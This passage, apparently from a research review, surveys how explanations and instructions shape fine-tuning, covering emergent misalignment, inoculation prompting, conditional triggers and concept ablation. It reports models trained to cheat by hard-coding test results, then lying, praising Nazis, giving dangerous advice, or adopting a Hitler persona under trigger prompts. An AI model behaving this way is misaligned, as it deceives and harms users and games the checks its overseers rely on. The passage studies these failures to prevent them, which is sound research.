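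Midtraining was also a weak substitute for missing examples. In another experiment, fine-tuning clearly demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, while the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and raised it from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. The Charter's clauses are fairly arbitrary, though, and nobody could derive its order of precedence among crews from an ideal of fairness. A value like affordability may carry over to new cases more easily than a procedure does.

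Most of these results come from single training runs in one invented setting. They still suggest that explanations influence a model most when the examples are ambiguous, and that developers should check its behavior as well as its statements.

### An instruction that absorbs the lesson

A dataset can teach something useful and something harmful that its owner can't easily separate, and fine-tuning on it can cause harmful behavior well outside the training task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be a malicious assistant", and the model partly learned the second.

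The team also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the users' messages to ask for such code openly, for instance to teach a security class, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. These models didn't become broadly malicious on the usual tests. The answers were identical, so the stated purpose had changed what the models learned.

Inoculation prompting turns this into a general method. During training, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* gives a simple example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish.", the model answers new questions in English but still in capitals. *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing that paper and a parallel one, describes a set of programming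 exercises in which every solution cheats by hard-coding the expected test results. The instruction there would be to cheat in this way.

The usual explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Fine-tuning on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ normally minimizes $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. With an added instruction $s$, it minimizes $-\log \pi(y \mid s, x)$. Suppose the model would start its answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 60% of the time with it. The instruction then lowers the loss for starting in Spanish from 4.6 to 0.5, so training does much less to make Spanish the model's default. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those from training.

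Anthropic has used the method in training its production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment from learning to cheat on tasks by 75–90%. It takes little effort, since one sentence can cover a whole dataset, but someone has to know what the unwanted behaviour is to ask for it. It also works poorly when the model can't or won't follow the instruction, as with a new skill or hate speech.

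### Prompts that bring it back

The unwanted behaviour may still appear under other instructions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well behaved in the usual tests, but it became misaligned when they gave it harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model.

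In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, but never mentioned his name. When asked its name in the format of those examples, a model trained without inoculation said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always prevented this once the instruction was removed. When the instruction was restored, the rate rose to almost 100%. The model also often said it was Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". After training with a different inoculation instruction, far fewer prompts triggered the behaviour. Results also varied greatly between training runs, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

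The models trained on code for teaching had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of ordinary questions when the prompt imitated a request for class materials, and to almost none otherwise. GPT-4o barely showed the effect.

The training data again fit two rules. A model could learn that the behaviour is acceptable when someone asks for it, which is what the developers meant, or that it should behave this way when the prompt looks roughly like the training prompt. The two rules predict different behaviour when the instruction's meaning is reversed, and the models often followed the second. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this reading. The behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one the training instruction produced.

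Triggers of this kind can arise without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model showed no misalignment when told "I feel bored on a road trip", but gave misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time. Mixing in safe recipes had made the misalignment depend on the subject of fish.

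Training a model on answers it had written itself under the instruction reduced the side effects. In one such test, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to harmless or opposite prompts, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included the exact training instruction. That rate was 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the side effects. Since reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own answers and reasoning, the side effects in production may be milder than in the worst of these experiments.

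Suppressing an unwanted behavior also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. For sycophancy, a useful model has to reject the user's false claim and give the correct answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely did both on a test about greatest common divisors.

### Feedback or instructions

Most of these methods don't use feedback as labellers give it. A critique is written after the model produces an output, but a specification or an inoculation instruction has to be ready before training on the examples begins.

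| Method | What the words are about | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in GPT-3's prompt | Why an example has its label | Explanation of a label, given before the model answers |
| C3PO | How the model should change its behaviour | Feedback, which GPT-4 turns into training examples |
| Model Spec Midtraining | Intended behaviour and its reasons | Instruction beforehand |
| Reasoned responses in *Teaching Claude Why* | Why an action or a piece of advice is right | Demonstration |
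| OpenAI's stories | What fictional AI systems do | Background reading beforehand |
| Inoculation prompting | The behaviour in the training examples | Instruction during training, absent afterwards |

C3PO is the closest to ordinary feedback, but its remarks are general requests that already include when they apply. A labeller who writes "don't say 'definitely'" about one answer doesn't specify when else the request applies. The experiments with documents show that models can learn different things from the same examples when given the reasons, but the developers had months to write a clear specification and could generate millions of tokens from it.

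Explaining the intended rule in advance also requires someone to foresee the ambiguity. Li and colleagues knew that cream cheese could stand for affordability or for America because they had designed the experiment that way. A labeller writing a critique can object to something that no specification mentions, and developers could then add the objection to the specification.

### Steering without words

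Words are not the only way to choose between rules that fit the same data. Concept ablation fine-tuning works inside the model. Researchers first look for directions in its internal activations that correspond to an unwanted concept. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one, then during fine-tuning they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along those directions. The model can't use the concept to reduce its loss, so it has to fit the examples some other way.

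In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) applied concept ablation fine-tuning to emergent misalignment. It made misaligned responses ten times rarer without any change to the training data, and the models learned the original task just as well. The method can also work when a misleading cue appears in every training example, so that the data contain no evidence against relying on the cue.

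An earlier version completely removed a planted link with gender. It was less reliable on a task that showed two multiple-choice questions at once and required the model to learn which one to answer. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025) reports success in 10 of 16 versions of that task.

Concept ablation avoids some problems of language because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence, but people must still identify the unwanted concept and find directions that represent it and little else. Riché and colleagues compared several methods across nine experiments, measuring how well each kept a wanted trait and suppressed an unwanted one. On average, concept ablation balanced these goals less well than their own method, inoculation adapters, in which a small removable set of weights supplies the unwanted trait during training.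 Plain adapters also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompts did. However, the differences between methods were uncertain, and no method was best on every measure.

Interventions inside a model can be ambiguous too. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined MEMIT, which changes specific facts in a model by adjusting selected weights. An edit that changes a person's workplace to Rome fits both "this person works in Rome" and "answer 'Rome' whenever this person comes up". When asked a different question about the same subject, edited models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70–75% of cases.
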